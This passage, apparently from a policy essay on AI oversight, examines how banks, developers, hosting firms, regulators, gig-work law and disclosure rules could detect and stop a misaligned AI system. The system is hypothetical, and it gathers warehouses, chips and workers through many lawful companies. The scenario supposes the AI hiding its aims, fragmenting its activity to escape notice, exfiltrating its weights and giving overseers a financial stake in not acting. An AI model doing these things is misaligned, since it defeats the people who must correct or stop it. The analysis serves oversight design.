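A bank that served the AI system would see its payments to landlords, couriers, hosting firms and directors, so it may see more of the system's activity than anyone else. But the bank would have weaker grounds for acting than the card networks had against spam sellers, who broke the networks' rules by selling counterfeits. Even in that case, only the owner of the copied brand could complain, and nobody has a similar complaint against a tenant who pays the rent on time. The system would also have a wider choice of banks, because banks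 would much rather serve an ordinary retailer than a seller of fake pills.

The researchers' method would carry over better. A purchase of a few tens of dollars revealed part of a seller's payment chain. An investigator could similarly take a job from the system and see which account paid for it. After enough jobs, and with help from the banks, the investigator could begin to connect the companies.

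Payment firms may not use their power to cut off a customer. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reported that Visa and Mastercard could shut out scammers, and the banks that serve them, but rarely did. Both companies said this was not their job. Mastercard kept a large database of businesses that had been in trouble elsewhere, yet it typically locked companies out only after intense public scrutiny.

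Suppose a bank earns $50,000 a year in fees from the AI system's companies, and a regulator can fine it $1 million for keeping them as customers. If the bank thinks there is a 2% chance of a fine in any year, the expected cost is $20,000 and it keeps them. At 10%, the expected cost is $100,000 and the bank closes the accounts.

### An identity for AI agents

One person owns the online shops and has the right to close them, but after two years doing so is not enough. The other companies have directors who each see only a small part of the business. Delaware law, for example, requires company directors to be human, so a court will always have a person to question, but that person may know nothing about the other companies.

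*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines how the law could connect an AI system's actions to one another. It opens with the example of a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent approved the connection or on whose behalf.

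The paper divides the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects an AI's actions to a human who may have to answer for them, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity groups AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agents that caused the harm.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. A fine on one copy of an AI system could fail for the same reasons.

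One proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. The law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried a digital signature made with the company's secret key. The AI in charge could give other agents narrower permissions, such as to inspect a network without changing it or to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the signature and the limit before accepting an order. An investigator could later trace any purchase through the chain of permissions to the company and its human owners.

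Payment companies have started to build similar checks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, has users sign a digital "mandate" that states what an agent may buy. The following month, Visa introduced a protocol to help shops tell approved agents from other software. Banks must also still identify their customers, whether a person or a program gives the instructions.

These checks mainly confirm that the account holder authorised a payment. The shop owner in the trade scenario authorised the system's payments by letting it reinvest the profits, so its rent and courier fees would pass.

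A-corps could reveal more if the register recorded which companies each system ran. Otherwise, a system that rented six warehouses through six companies would look like six small tenants. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AI systems would create enormous numbers of companies, since each one costs money to register and fund. Those costs may stop a system from creating a company for every errand, but they would be unlikely to stop it from creating one for every warehouse.

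Once investigators have identified the system, somebody still needs a reason to stop it. Arbel and colleagues rely on liability. An A-corp that harms people has to pay damages, which leaves its AI managers with fewer resources for their own goals. But a system that pays its suppliers and obeys the law may owe no damages. An A-corp would also remove the retired accountants, who might have refused to sign. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued instead for banning algorithms from running businesses, on the grounds that allowing it would mostly help criminals.

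### Hosting firms and the developer

A hosting firm knows how much computing a customer rents but usually not what the customer uses it for. Each of the thirty firms in the scenario also sees only its own share. Oversight would be easier if the system needed large clusters of advanced chips, because fewer firms could supply them, but running online shops takes only ordinary servers.

The developer could be the strongest oversight point, depending on where the model runs. Many leading AI companies run their best models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. If the system in the scenario relied on such a service, its developer could stop it by refusing its requests, even if it had signed many leases. The scenario therefore seems to require a model that somebody else can run, such as one whose weights anyone may download. A system that copied its weights off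 the developer's computers without permission would no longer be relying only on ordinary trade.

A developer that runs the model can also compare the system's requests across all its companies. The developer would still have to look for the pattern among a great many customers, and if it acted, it would lose a paying customer.

New laws give developers another reason to act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

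Whether these laws would cover the trade scenario depends on their definitions. Arbel and colleagues point out that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers therefore have to think about loss of control in advance. But the risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and a slow accumulation of leases may not qualify as an incident.

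The duty to report what has already happened is narrower still. Reportable incidents under SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. In the trade scenario, nobody gets hurt and the system may have deceived nobody. Developers who discovered its aims after two years might have no duty under SB 53 to report them as an incident. A better trigger would be the discovery that a model in use is pursuing aims its developer did not intend and has acquired property or money to do so.

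### Workers' organisations and the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to protect them. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes its main requirements. Workers can get information about the automated systems that manage them, ask for a human to review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also helps establish whether they are employees or self-employed. Platforms must declare work in the country where people do it, which should make the work easier to trace.

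Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the first three the day before, and Haász adds Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About half of the other countries were debating bills. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher wrote in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that the upper house of Germany's parliament had recently been asking the government for a draft.

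Even full compliance with the directive would reveal little about a misaligned client, because the rights concern how a platform's software treats its workers. A courier could find out why the app had suspended her without learning what her client did with the parcels. The directive would help more if the AI system ran its own platform. Human review would then put a person inside the operation, with access to records that no courier sees.

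Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracting in food delivery, so that platforms would have to employ riders directly. Such a rule could also help investigators, because each intermediary further separates the worker from whoever is paying for the work.

Workers can learn more about their work by sharing records. The study of 258 UK Uber drivers used data from 1.5 million trips to measure changes in pay that no driver could have measured alone. Couriers who combined their job histories might find that hundreds of deliveries had gone to companies with the same address. The directive requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another, which would make sharing records easier. A workers' organisation could then question the platform or call a strike, although most gig workers' strikes have been about pay.

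### Adding up lawful tasks

None of these measures would reliably detect a pattern made entirely of lawful tasks, because nearly all of them depend on a suspicious job, a broken rule or an injured person. The alternative is a rule about totals, which financial law already has. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's shares generally has to disclose the stake, even if every purchase was lawful and every seller saw only a small trade.

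A regulator could require the same kind of disclosure when the companies that one AI system runs reach a certain combined size, measured in computing power, property or people hired. Suppose each of the thirty hosting firms rents the system 200 advanced chips, and firms have to report only customers with more than 1,000. No firm would report the system, although it has 6,000 chips in total. To apply the rule to the combined total, the regulator needs reports on smaller customers from every firm and a register that shows which customers belong together.

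Disclosure also needs a consequence, such as requiring the system to stop expanding until its developer or an independent examiner has checked what the purchases were for. This would delay an honest AI-run business, but it would also mean that a misaligned one faced questions before the council had spent its taxes and the town had come to depend on them.

Regulators are few, and the system cannot choose a different planning authority for the same piece of land. But regulators see only what the law requires firms to report, and those in one country have little power over servers in another. Officials are also unlikely to be penalized for overlooking a lawful pattern. Publishing the totals would help, because journalists and rival businesses would have their own reasons to look.

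### Support for people who refuse

Oversight can fail even after someone spots the problem if the people who have to act cannot afford to. Income support could help some of them, depending on how it is paid.

In the example of the 1,000 signatures, a selfish person gains $49.90 by signing, and would gain just as much if everyone also received $1,000 a month whether or not they signed. Unconditional support helps someone who already wants to refuse but needs the fee, such as a driver with a car loan. But paying 100,000 potential couriers $1,000 a month to stop one AI system would cost $100 million a month, and the system might still find the 1,000 it needed.

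Supporting firms only when they end a contract would cost much less. If each of the thirty hosting firms earned $20,000 a month from the system, replacing that income for six months would cost $3.6 million. A regulator's order to drop the customer could trigger the payment automatically and protect the firms from being sued for breaking their contracts.

Compensation could also encourage firms to accept doubtful customers, since somebody else would cover their losses. Paying only part of the lost income, and nothing to firms that signed up after a public warning, would reduce the problem. A town could prepare by saving some of its new tax revenue instead of spending it all on hiring teachers. The savings would give the council time to find other income before it had to close a school.

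### Captured overseers, relocation and false alarms

The system can give overseers, as well as couriers, a financial reason to cooperate without bribing them. A hiring platform earns commission, a bank earns fees, and a government that enforces the rules strictly may lose investment to one that doesn't. The unanimity rule that protected Dal Bó's voters may offer a partial defence. If a bank, a planning office and a computing regulator could each stop the system on its own, the system would have to satisfy all three. Any one of them could also block a harmless business, so businesses would need a quick way to appeal.

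An AI system that loses a host or hiring site could also find another, just as most of the spam sellers in McCoy and colleagues' study found another bank after a complaint. But it cannot move a warehouse, a power connection or a planning permit, and a small number of authorities control these. They are also the system's most lasting purchases, so watching them would matter more than watching errands.

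Screening also flags some honest people. The rules for RentAHuman wrongly flagged one of roughly 252 harmless listings, or about 0.4%. Suppose a much larger platform has a million clients, of which 100 are companies run by a misaligned system. If the screen caught all 100 and wrongly flagged honest clients at the same rate, it would also flag almost 4,000 of them, so more than 97% of its alarms would be false. One person spending half an hour on each alarm would need about a year to check them all.

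Some of that harm would fall on workers, who lose the job when the platform blocks the client. Simet and Bacciarelli note that gig workers can already lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their account. A right to human review would help them only if the review came before they needed the money. Limits on large totals would affect far fewer honest people, since hardly any of them rent six warehouses and thousands of chips.
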